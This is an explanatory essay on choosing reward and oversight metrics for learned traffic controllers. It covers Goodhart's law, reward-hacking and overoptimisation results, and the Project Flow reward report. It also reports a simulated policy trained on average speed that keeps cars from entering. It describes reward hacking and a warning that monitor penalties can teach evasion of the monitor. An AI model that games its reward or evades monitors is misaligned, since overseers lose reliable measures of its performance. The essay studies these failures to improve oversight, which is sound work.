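# Which performance metrics to put in a learned controller's reward and which to keep for oversight

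## What a controller is rewarded for and what its operators measure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score higher. When such a program runs a physical process, such as setting the speeds of a group of cars on a freeway, engineers call it a controller. Its designers have to decide which measurements make up the score. Its operators also need measurements to tell whether the controller is doing its job, and it is not obvious that these should be the same ones. Road traffic is a good place to study this choice because most of what people want from a road can be measured, and the measurements do not always improve together.

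### Policy, reward and return

Time in reinforcement learning advances in steps. At each step the controller receives some observations, such as the speeds of nearby cars, takes an action, such as a small acceleration, and gets back a single number, the reward. The policy is the learned rule that leads from observations to actions. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a map from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may contain some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the first step to the last:

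return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H

Here r with a subscript is the reward at that step, H is the last step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, a reward 693 steps ahead counts half as much as one received now. If each step lasts a fifth of a second, 693 steps last a little over two minutes, and a jam ten minutes away counts about 5% as much as one happening now.

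Training proceeds in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples; in a traffic simulation, an episode might be one simulated hour. A collision can end the episode early, which engineers call early termination, and the controller then receives no reward for the remaining steps. This lowers its total reward if those steps would have added a positive amount, but raises it if they would have added a negative one. The driving simulations in highway-env therefore forbid negative rewards, which could give a controller a higher total for crashing than for driving on.

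### Outcomes, and four uses for a metric

People want outcomes such as short journeys and no crashes. A metric, such as average speed on a stretch of freeway, is only a proxy for an outcome. A driver who waits ten minutes just before the stretch has a bad journey, but the average speed doesn't include that wait.

Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. They also require that the learner be able to measure its success explicitly and often. In traffic, these requirements conflict. Door-to-door journey time is close to what drivers care about, but it can be measured only once per trip, after hundreds or thousands of actions have contributed to it. Speed can be measured at every step. Designers therefore tend to settle for a proxy, a measurement that stands in for an outcome that is harder to measure or optimise.

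Designers can use a metric in several ways. They can put it in the reward. They can impose a limit on it that training or a separate safety layer must respect, regardless of how much reward exceeding the limit would bring. They can leave it out of the reward but still use it to select a policy, either by training twenty policies and keeping the one with the best journey times, or by adjusting the training settings until the metric looks good. Or they can reserve it for oversight and use it only to judge the finished policy. Average speed could serve in any of these roles. The role matters because a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

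Gilbert and colleagues built a documentation template, the Reward Report, around this kind of decision. A system's designers keep updating the report for as long as the system runs. The part that records what the system optimises has two separate entries for metrics. "Performance metrics" are the measurements in the reward, together with any that the designers use to tune the system without including them in the reward. "Oversight metrics" are measurements that stay out of the reward but still matter to whoever supervises the system. The template's example is differences in performance between demographic groups. Limits have no separate entry among the metrics, but a much later question covers the standards of performance and safety that the system has to meet.

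Gilbert and colleagues report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that has run at the University of Minnesota since 1997. The site ranks films by a weighted sum, with 0.9 for the predicted rating and 0.1 for recent popularity, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as the reward. The researchers who run the site compare candidate prediction models on other measures, including accuracy and the diversity of the resulting lists. They also track the number of users, monthly activity and logins, but don't optimise for any of these.

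### Stop-and-go waves

Stop-and-go waves grow out of ordinary driving once there are enough cars per kilometre, even without an accident or lane closure. One driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes harder, and some way back the cars come to a halt. The halt then travels along the road against the direction of the traffic.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, deliberately produced stop-and-go waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around and told the drivers to behave as in rush hour and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in every run. One car could switch to automatic speed control, which was based on holding the average speed of the traffic. A car that does this covers the same distance in the same time as its neighbours, but it lets a gap open when the car in front speeds up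 and uses up the gap when that car brakes, so it passes much less of the braking on to the cars behind.

In their first experiment, the researchers raised the controller's target speed step by step. At 7.5 m/s, the spread of speeds (the standard deviation over all cars) was 81% lower than during the wave, and hard braking had dropped from 8.58 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.12. At 8.0 m/s, the target exceeded the speed of the surrounding traffic and a wave came back. The controller also contains a limit in the sense above. It commands the target speed only while the gap in front is large, lowers the command as the gap shrinks, and commands a full stop at 4.5 metres, or at 7.5 metres if the car is closing on the one ahead at 3 m/s.

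To say what this did for the road as a whole takes three quantities. Density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road. Speed is the average over those vehicles. Throughput, or flow, is the number of vehicles that pass a point, or leave a stretch, per hour. They are tied together:

flow = density × speed

If traffic moves at 25 km/h, a 25-kilometre stretch of it passes a point on the roadside in an hour, so the number of cars that pass is 25 times the number per kilometre. The ring held 21 cars in 0.26 km, about 81 per kilometre. During the wave they averaged 22.6 km/h, which gives 1,827 vehicles an hour. At the best setting they averaged 25.8 km/h, which gives 2,085, a gain of 14%.

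That gain is less certain than the drop in braking. The run's highest throughput, 2,133 vehicles an hour, came in its last interval, after the human driver had taken back control and the wave was returning. In another experiment, with a different control law and 22 cars, the spread of speeds fell by 55%, but throughput also fell by 2.5%. These are single runs of a few minutes each, so a 2.5% change may be noise. Still, smoothness and throughput are separate measurements, and the ring experiments give much better evidence of an improvement in smoothness.

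On the ring, density cannot change, so throughput and average speed rise and fall together. On a freeway, density can change because cars enter and leave. Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen, in *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning*, simulated a straight highway with a merge that sets off waves. When 10% of the cars were automated and ran a learned policy, the waves almost disappeared, throughput rose by 13% and average speed almost doubled. Since throughput is density times average speed, density must have fallen by roughly 40%. A reader who saw only the speed figure would greatly overestimate how much more traffic the road was carrying.

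It is unclear how well these results carry over to real roads. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) reports that a single controlled vehicle in one of the four lanes of Interstate 24 near Nashville reduced the oscillations in speed around it. Engineers designed that controller by hand, as they did the ones on the ring. Kreidieh and colleagues report gains for their learned policy from simulations in Flow, a software framework that connects reinforcement learning to traffic simulators. *Flow* (2017), the paper that introduced the framework, claims average speeds at least 40% above those of human driving with 5–10% of the vehicles automated.

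### The Project Flow report

One of the worked examples in Gilbert and colleagues' paper is a Reward Report for a hypothetical traffic controller at a freeway exit in California, where Route 24 (CA-24) meets Telegraph Avenue on the border of Oakland and Berkeley. The example was inspired by Kreidieh and colleagues' simulations, and the dates, official meetings and residents' complaints in its changelog are invented. It is therefore not evidence of how such a controller behaves on a real road, but it does provide a complete specification, with the reward, its constants and the list of unrewarded metrics in one place.

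In the sketch, automated cars that approach the exit subscribe to a central controller, which the state transport department, Caltrans, operates. For each car the controller observes its speed and lane, and the speeds and distances of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. It sends back a recommended acceleration, which the car may decline to follow exactly. Training takes place in a simulation of 800 metres of freeway. An episode lasts 3,600 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, which makes 18,000 steps (the published text has 1,800, apparently a slip). At each step the controller receives

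r = v_des − |v_des − v| − α Σ max(h_max − h_i, 0)

The first term in the formula is the desired speed, v_des, a constant 25 m/s (90 km/h). It adds the same reward for every step that the episode lasts, which Gilbert and colleagues explain as a way to discourage collisions, since a collision stops the reward. The next term subtracts the absolute difference between v_des and v, the current average speed of the traffic.

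Up to the desired speed these two parts reduce to something much simpler. If v is no more than v_des, then |v_des − v| is just v_des − v, and

v_des − (v_des − v) = v

The reward per step is 10 when traffic averages 10 m/s and 20 when it averages 20 m/s. Above 25 m/s the reward falls as speed rises, so an average of 30 m/s also gives 20. Speeds at a congested exit will mostly be below the 25 m/s target, where the reward for each step equals the average speed, leaving aside the last part of the formula.

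That last part concerns the automated cars' following distances. The time headway h_i is the gap in seconds between automated car i and the vehicle ahead of it. The threshold h_max is 1 second and, despite its name, works as a minimum. A car that keeps at least that gap incurs no penalty, and below it the penalty grows with the shortfall. The penalty is summed over all the automated cars and scaled down by α, set at 0.1. A car following at 0.6 seconds therefore adds a penalty of 0.04 per step. A car with no gap at all adds only 0.1, so ten such cars would cancel out 1 m/s of average speed. Gilbert and colleagues include the penalty because short gaps are known to set off waves. In terms of Sutton and Barto's advice, it is a "how", because it rewards a style of driving that ought to lead to the result.

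The Project Flow formula contains one speed for the whole system, so it doesn't reflect differences between vehicles. The standard "desired velocity" reward in Flow's code library takes each vehicle's deviation from the target speed, squares the deviations, adds them and takes the square root, then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 25 m/s and there are two cars. If both drive at 15 m/s, the library's reward is 0.60. If one drives at 5 m/s and the other at 25 m/s, the average is still 15 m/s and the speed part of the Project Flow formula is still 15, but the library's reward drops to 0.43. Stop-and-go waves consist of uneven speeds, so the two rewards can differ in the traffic that the controller is meant to fix.

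Gilbert and colleagues then list the metrics that the sketched system keeps out of its reward and uses for evaluation:

- throughput, the number of vehicles leaving the controlled region per hour, where more than the baseline is good
- density, the number of vehicles in a fixed region, where fewer is good
- the average velocity of the vehicles, where higher is good
- the average time that vehicles spend in the region, where less is good
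- the longest time that any one vehicle spends in the region during an evaluation, where less is good
- the length of the simulated episode, where longer is good because collisions end episodes early

Engineers also inspect graphs that plot each vehicle's position against time, on which a wave shows up as a diagonal band.

The template includes two questions for designers about every oversight metric: "Why aren't they part of the reward signal, and why must they be monitored?" The Project Flow entry mostly covers the second. It lists whether higher or lower is better for each metric, with the added assumption that higher throughput goes with fewer waves. It gives no reason for leaving any of the six metrics out of the reward.

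## Why a metric that is optimised becomes a weaker check

The usual reason for keeping a metric out of the reward is that training on it makes it a worse guide to the outcome. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Every metric differs from the outcome it stands for. It may be noisy, cover only part of the outcome, or count something that merely tends to go with it.
2. Training and selection favour policies with high scores, and a policy can score high by being good or by having a large error in its favour.
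3. The finished policy's score therefore tends to overstate its quality, and the score alone doesn't show by how much.
4. A metric that played no part in training or selection has errors that nobody selected for, so it gives a fairer reading.

This depends on the held-out metric's errors being unrelated to the rewarded metric's errors, which is often doubtful. Designers who hold a metric out also give up information that could have improved the policy, and if nothing in the reward covers the same outcome, training may sacrifice that outcome altogether.

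### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Campbell's law, a similar claim about social indicators, may be older.

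*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a metric and a goal.

In the regressional case, selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. Suppose engineers train twenty policies, run each for one simulated hour and keep the one with the highest average speed. The policy they keep is probably good, but it probably also had an easy hour, with few trucks or little traffic on the ramp. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus random noise, and consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

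In the extremal case, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In ordinary traffic, cars that leave longer gaps set off fewer waves. But a policy rewarded for gap length without an upper bound could leave ten seconds between cars, which would limit a lane to 360 vehicles an hour. The Project Flow reward avoids this because its penalty for short headways stops at one second.

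The causal case arises when a metric and a goal move together, but changing the metric directly doesn't change the goal. For example, light traffic reduces both hard braking and journey times. A controller that prevents hard braking doesn't make traffic lighter, so journey times may not fall.

In the adversarial case, someone with other goals responds to the metric. If Caltrans paid a fleet operator according to the average speed of its subscribed cars, the operator could unsubscribe the ones in the slow lane. A learned policy is a debatable example, because one that speeds cars up only as they pass the roadside sensor has much the same effect as a cheating contractor but has no goal apart from its reward.

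A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional case doesn't sound like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because the relationship between score and quality doesn't collapse in the regressional case. The score overstates quality by a predictable amount, which one can calculate with a few assumptions.

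### A thousand policies and two metrics

Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate policies whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Metrics A and B each measure that quality with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1.

Suppose the designer selects on A alone. Scores on A have variance 1 + 1 = 2, and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Half the variance in the scores comes from quality and half from error, so on average half of the winner's score, about 2.29, comes from quality. Because the designer did not use metric B in the selection, its errors still average zero, and the winner's expected score on B is also about 2.29. Comparing the two scores therefore reveals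 the inflation in A.

If the designer selects on the average of A and B, the error variance falls to 0.5 and the total variance to 1.5. The winner scores about 3.97, and two-thirds of that score, 2.65, is real rather than error.

| | Select on A, hold out B | Select on the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 4.58 | 3.97 |
| Expected true quality | 2.29 | 2.65 |
| Overstatement | 2.29 | 1.32 |
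| Reading on a held-out metric | 2.29 | none |

Using both metrics gives a policy that is about 15% better and a score that is less inflated. But the winner's own measurements don't show that its score is still inflated. A and B both read about 3.97 because the selection favoured candidates that both metrics overestimated, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the score is accurate.

A designer who knows the variances doesn't need a held-out metric, because multiplying the score by the share of its variance that comes from quality (a half for A alone, two-thirds for the average) gives the right expected value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional case the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, for this reason. The designer could estimate the variances from how A and B vary together across all 1,000 candidates. So, on the example's assumptions, the best course is to select on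 both metrics and then scale the score down, which is a serious argument against holding metrics out.

The correction works only if the errors are roughly normal and the winner comes from the pool used to estimate the variances. Reinforcement learning has no fixed pool. Each update moves the policy towards higher reward, and the policy may come to behave unlike anything in the data the designer used to estimate the errors.

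### When a higher score means a worse policy

With normally distributed errors, true quality keeps rising as more policies are tried, but only half as fast as the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on the tail of the error distribution (how often very large errors occur). If very large errors are common enough, the top scores belong mostly to policies with huge errors, and optimising the metric further is useless for the goal (their "weak" law) or harmful to it (the "strong" law). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful.

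*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of the harmful case. A text generator produces one of three outputs:

| Output | How often | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature on which the rare one of the three outputs scores high. Over the generator's ordinary output, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, so a designer who checked the reward before training would be satisfied with it. Full optimisation then selects the rare output, which is the worst of the three.

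Mild optimisation of the same reward improves the average acceptability of the output. A single random output averages 0.74, and keeping the highest-reward output of four raises the average to 0.84. With nineteen draws the average is slightly lower than with a single draw, and with a hundred it is 0.47. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the general condition for the number of draws at which true reward peaks. Using this condition requires knowing how true reward changes with the proxy near the top of the scale, which can't be learned from the proxy alone.

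Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against a learned reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold" model, a synthetic measure of quality. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score from the learned reward model kept rising, so anyone tracking only the proxy would have seen steady improvement. Drawing on this result, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a rising proxy as an incident when its relationship to an independent reference is weakening, even if no metric has crossed a threshold.

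### Outcomes that the reward leaves out

The discussion so far assumes that the reward metric and the oversight metric measure the same thing. If the oversight metric is instead the only measure of something people care about, leaving it out of the reward can lead to worse results.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the main theoretical result. In its model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The reward covers only some of the attributes, and the optimiser raises the reward until it approaches its highest feasible value.

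If this process settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by reducing it and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, so the process would not yet have settled.

The lowest possible value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions to show that total utility falls below any given level. The set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. They show that compactness is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every incomplete reward.

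For example, this might happen on a freeway with an on-ramp. Let x be the quality of service on the freeway and y the quality of service on the ramp, both at least 0, with road capacity limiting x + y to at most 1. Suppose that the benefit to all drivers is x + 2y, but the controller's reward is only x. Traffic starts in a jam, with x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, so the benefit is 1.2 and some capacity is unused.

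Training first raises x to 0.5 without changing y, which increases the benefit to 1.5. The spare capacity is then used up, so further gains in x have to come from the ramp. Training ends at x = 1 and y = 0, with a benefit of 1.0.

The early part of this path matters for traffic because stop-and-go waves are wasteful, and removing them need not make anyone worse off. In Stern and colleagues' first ring experiment, hard braking fell and throughput rose at the best setting. An unrewarded outcome can therefore improve for some time during optimisation. The theorem concerns what happens if optimisation continues after the waste is gone.

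Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion with a model from economics, in which an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that no unevaluated kind gets more effort than it would in the ideal division. They say this shows that reward hacking is inevitable, but that claim is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof compares the result with the ideal, not with what people had before.

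The shortfall can also be small. Suppose there are two equally valuable kinds of quality, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. An agent that gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true objective puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated kind, and total quality is about 5% below the ideal. The model also assumes that effort on one kind never improves another, but the ring experiments are a counterexample.

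Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the system can hold the omitted attributes at their current values, any gain in a suitably defined reward is a real gain. In practice this requires a limit on each omitted attribute, which is hard to set for attributes that nobody has listed. People can also revise the reward at regular intervals to cover whatever they then value most at the margin. This guarantees improvement if the system changes the world slowly enough and reduces omitted attributes only to free resources that it uses to increase rewarded ones. If it can destroy resources for a tiny gain in reward, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

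People can revise a reward in this way only if they observe the attributes it leaves out. The theorem is therefore a reason not to leave an outcome unprotected, but also a reason to measure outcomes that aren't in the reward and to act on the measurements.

### Holding out a second measurement

One way to address the objection is to hold out a second measurement of a rewarded outcome instead of the whole outcome. For example, designers could reward short journeys using the average speed that cars report, and keep journey times from number-plate cameras as the check. Training then favours shorter journeys, and the omitted-attribute theorem no longer applies to them. In the thousand-policy example, A and B likewise measured the same quality, and holding out B lost 0.36 of it.

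Checking A against B works less well when the two measurements share errors. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5. After selection on A, A reads 4.58 and B reads about 3.44, while the true quality is 2.29, so B shows only half of the inflation in A. If the errors are identical, B also reads 4.58 and shows none of it.

In traffic, the simulator is a likely source of shared error, because speed, throughput and journey time computed in one simulation all depend on the same model of how people drive. If simulated drivers leave room for merging cars more readily than real drivers do, a policy that relies on this will look good on all three metrics.

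*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises such errors by calling two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, unless both models rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies as equal. A held-out metric therefore gives a more independent check if it is measured in a different simulator or on the road.

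The reply also doesn't help when an outcome has only one usable measurement. Designers then have to choose between training on that measurement to improve the outcome and keeping it out of training as a check. Requiring the metric to stay within a limit is a partial compromise, although training still puts pressure on the metric near that limit. The same tension appears when designers reward a system for passing a monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) finds that a monitor's penalty has to be large enough to suppress hacking, but warns that a dominant penalty risks teaching the system to evade the monitor.

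### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

This problem would matter less if designers could find a proxy that was always safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when one exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, one policy has a higher proxy return and the other has a higher true return. If there is no such pair, moving to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

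They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

This robot has only eight policies, but most learned policies choose actions with probabilities that can vary continuously. For sets of such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value.

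This happens because expected return adds up the reward for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes it. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies. Unless two reward functions point the same way, some small change in those frequencies raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. On the freeway, moving 0.1 from the ramp to the main road is such a change. The result also holds among near-optimal policies, so better training doesn't avoid it.

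Adding throughput and journey time to a reward based on speed may make it a much better proxy. The broader reward is still hackable unless its weights reproduce the true ranking exactly, so an independent check is still needed.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* fixes a gap in the proof by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on a single line. But a designer can't find such a proxy without knowing the true ranking.

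These results cover environments with finitely many states and actions. They also use a strict definition, in which a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the two differ by a trivial amount or training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as occurring only if the optimised policy is worse than a chosen baseline.

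*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the strict definition of reward hacking to the path that training actually takes. It studies systems that are rewarded whenever an automatic checker accepts their answers, even if the answers are wrong. Suppose that at first the checker accepts 50% of all answers (45% correct and 5% wrong), and later it accepts 80% (60% correct and 20% wrong). The wrong share of accepted answers has grown from a tenth to a quarter, but the system also gives more correct answers that the checker accepts. Reward hacking in the strict sense begins only when these correct accepted answers start to fall. Likewise, a widening gap between a rewarded metric and a held-out one is a reason to distrust the rewarded score, but it doesn't show that the policy has got worse unless the held-out metric declines.

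### How often optimisation backfires

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such declines in small artificial environments (grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states). They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to create proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, a substantial minority, true reward peaked and then fell. Because the reward functions were not designed to capture a goal, this figure doesn't estimate how often such declines would occur in traffic control.

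In their geometric explanation, the visit frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. As long as the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, training that starts inside the solid improves both until it reaches a face. It then has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The freeway example follows this pattern, with the benefit rising until the road reached capacity and then falling as training moved along that limit.

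Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved through the space of visit frequencies drops below sin θ times the size of the proxy's reward vector.

The same geometry applies to x and y on the freeway. The reward x and the benefit x + 2y are 63 degrees apart, and sin 63° is 0.89. The reward rises by 1 per unit of distance while spare capacity lasts, but by only 0.71 along the capacity limit. Because 0.71 is below 0.89, the rule stops training at the turn, where the benefit peaks at 1.5.

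Allowing for too large an angle can stop training while the true benefit is still rising. If the true benefit had been 2x + y, the angle would have been only 27 degrees, and further training would have raised the benefit from 1.5 to 2. A designer who allowed for 63 degrees would have stopped at 1.5 and missed a quarter of the achievable benefit. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

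*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable optimiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also argues that when the optimiser's capability is limited, some proxy still improves on the status quo. A controller that can only adjust the speeds of a few cars is already heavily limited, which is somewhat reassuring, but the result doesn't establish how much optimisation is too much.

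Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating how far the proxy is from the true reward through a direct but expensive evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. On a road, this could mean timing a sample of journeys from door to door and keeping those times out of training.

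## Choosing which measure of traffic flow to reward

Designers of a traffic controller usually reward a measure they can compute at every step from the traffic on the stretch of road it controls. Six such measures are common. Each omits something, so a controller can improve the number without shortening journeys. In the table, a queue is the number of stationary cars at one moment, and waiting time is the time a car spends stationary.

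| Measure | What it omits | How a controller can improve the number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Cars outside the measured area, and how many cars get through | Keep cars from entering |
| Throughput | Which cars get through, and how long they waited | Serve the busy entrance and neglect the quiet one |
| Density | Cars outside the measured area | Admit fewer cars |
| Queue length | Cars that creep forward, and queues beyond the sensors | Keep cars rolling slowly, or move the queue out of range |
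| Waiting time | Time lost by driving slowly | Keep cars rolling slowly |
| Travel time | Time before entry, and trips that never finish | Leave the slowest trips unfinished |

### Holding cars back

Suppose 21 cars each cover 500 metres at 20 m/s, which takes them 25 seconds. A controller then holds one car at the ramp so that it doesn't disturb the others, and the other twenty speed up to 25 m/s. The mean speed of all 21 cars rises by 19%:

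(20 × 25 + 0) / 21 = 23.8 m/s

The twenty moving cars now take 20 seconds each. If the clock for the held car stops at 300 seconds, mean travel time rises by a third:

(20 × 20 + 300) / 21 = 33 seconds

Holding a car back can be useful. The twenty drivers save 100 seconds between them, so a hold that delays the ramp driver by less than 100 seconds lowers mean travel time too. But mean speed is 23.8 m/s throughout the hold, whether it lasts a minute or an hour, so mean speed can't be used to tell a useful hold from a harmful one.

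The controller can gain only so much by holding cars if the average includes them. With five cars held and twenty moving at 25 m/s, mean speed is back to 20 m/s, and holding a sixth car brings it below its original level. If the held cars wait outside the measured area, this limit disappears, and mean speed is 25 m/s however many drivers are waiting.

The "desired velocity" reward in Flow's code library is less vulnerable to a controller that holds one car back so the others can drive faster, because it squares each car's deviation from the target speed. With a target of 25 m/s, the reward is 0.80 when all 21 cars drive at 20 m/s and 0.78 when one car stands still and the other twenty drive at 25 m/s. But it too covers only the cars on the road, so if the held car waits outside, the reward rises to its maximum of 1.

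Density also leaves out vehicles waiting to enter, so a controller rewarded only for low density would do best by closing the road. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour enter a freeway and drive at 90 km/h. Density is flow divided by speed, so there are 22.2 vehicles per kilometre. If the controller admits only 1,600 an hour and speed stays the same, density drops to 17.8 per kilometre. That looks like 20% less congestion, but throughput has also fallen by 20%. If 2,000 vehicles an hour still arrive, 400 are waiting at the entrance after an hour, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes.

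### Average speed and outflow on a simulated merge

Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, found that a learned controller does exploit the entrance in this way. They simulated a 700-metre main road joined by a ramp, with 2,000 vehicles an hour due to arrive on the main road and 200 on the ramp. A tenth of the main-road vehicles were automated, and one central policy controlled up to five of them at a time. A simulated vehicle can enter only when there is room, so an automated car that slows just after entering stops the cars behind it from entering.

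The policy was trained with each of three rewards: the Flow library's reward with a penalty for short headways, the average speed of all vehicles on the road, and outflow, which is the number of vehicles that leave during a step. The baseline was simulated human driving.

| Reward | Outflow (vehicles/hour) | Inflow (vehicles/hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human driving) | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.3 |
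| Flow library | 1,725 | 1,769 | 19.0 |
| Average speed | 1,379 | 1,408 | 19.3 |
| Outflow | 1,804 | 1,865 | 16.2 |

The policy trained on average speed achieved the highest average speed, more than two and a half times that of human drivers, but it let 11% fewer vehicles through than they did. Its average speed was 2% higher than that of the policy trained on the Flow library's reward, and its outflow was 20% lower.

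The speed-trained policy saves each driver about 7 seconds on the road compared with the outflow-trained one, because a car covers the 700 metres in 36 seconds at 19.3 m/s and in 43 seconds at 16.2 m/s. But it also keeps more cars from entering. With 2,200 vehicles an hour due to arrive, the speed-trained policy kept out about 220 cars over a run of 1,000 seconds, and the outflow-trained policy about 93. If the excluded cars formed a single queue, a driver who arrived at the end of the run would wait about 9 minutes under the speed-trained policy and 3 minutes under the outflow-trained one.

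Another weakness of the average used in earlier Flow experiments is that it counts every time step equally, however many vehicles are on the road. It takes the mean speed of the vehicles present at each step, then averages those means over the run. If two cars drive at 25 m/s for half the run and forty drive at 5 m/s for the other half, the metric is 15 m/s. Weighting by the number of cars present would give about 6 m/s.

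Cui and colleagues chose to reward outflow because delaying vehicles at the entrance eventually reduces the number that leave. They point out that average speed, outflow and average delay would rank policies in the same order if inflow were constant. The rankings differ because the controller can change the inflow.

Three policies were trained for each reward, and the one with the highest return was run in 100 simulations. The differences in outflow are far too large to be chance variation between simulations, but with only three training runs per reward, another set might produce somewhat different policies. The result is still a direct warning about the Project Flow sketch. Below 25 m/s, its reward is average speed minus a small headway penalty, and neither term accounts for cars that haven't entered.

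### What can check outflow

Over any period, the number of vehicles that leave a road equals the number that enter minus the increase in the number on the road:

outflow = inflow − growth in vehicles on the road

A controller can therefore raise outflow for a while without admitting more traffic, by emptying the road before the measurement ends. In a run of 1,000 seconds, finishing with twenty fewer cars on the road would add 72 vehicles an hour to outflow, almost as much as the outflow reward gained over the Flow library's reward. Comparing outflow with inflow shows whether this has happened. In the merge experiment, inflow rose by even more than outflow, so the gain did not come from emptying the road.

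Outflow also counts all vehicles equally, whichever entrance they use. In the simulated merge, 2,000 vehicles an hour arrived on the main road alone, and the best policy's total outflow was 1,804. A controller could therefore keep every ramp driver waiting and fill the exit with main-road traffic without reducing its reward. This might even increase the reward, because merging cars set off waves. Cui and colleagues report totals that don't separate the two entrances, so readers can't tell from them whether this happened.

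Two checks cover most of what the reward misses. One is the queue at each entrance, measured far enough back to include drivers who haven't reached the controlled stretch. The other is the longest delay of any vehicle, timed from when it joins that queue to when it leaves the road. Cui and colleagues mention minimising the longest delay as an alternative objective, since this prevents a controller from making one group of drivers wait too long. For most purposes, the longest delay is better as a check than as a reward, because a single driver determines its value.

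None of the six oversight metrics in the Project Flow sketch measures the entry queue. If the controller kept cars out, density would fall, average velocity would rise, and both the average and the longest time in the region would probably fall, because these four metrics cover only vehicles already inside. Episode length wouldn't change unless this led to crashes. Only throughput would reveal the problem, so designers who move it into the reward should add entry queues to the oversight metrics to keep an independent check on the entrance.

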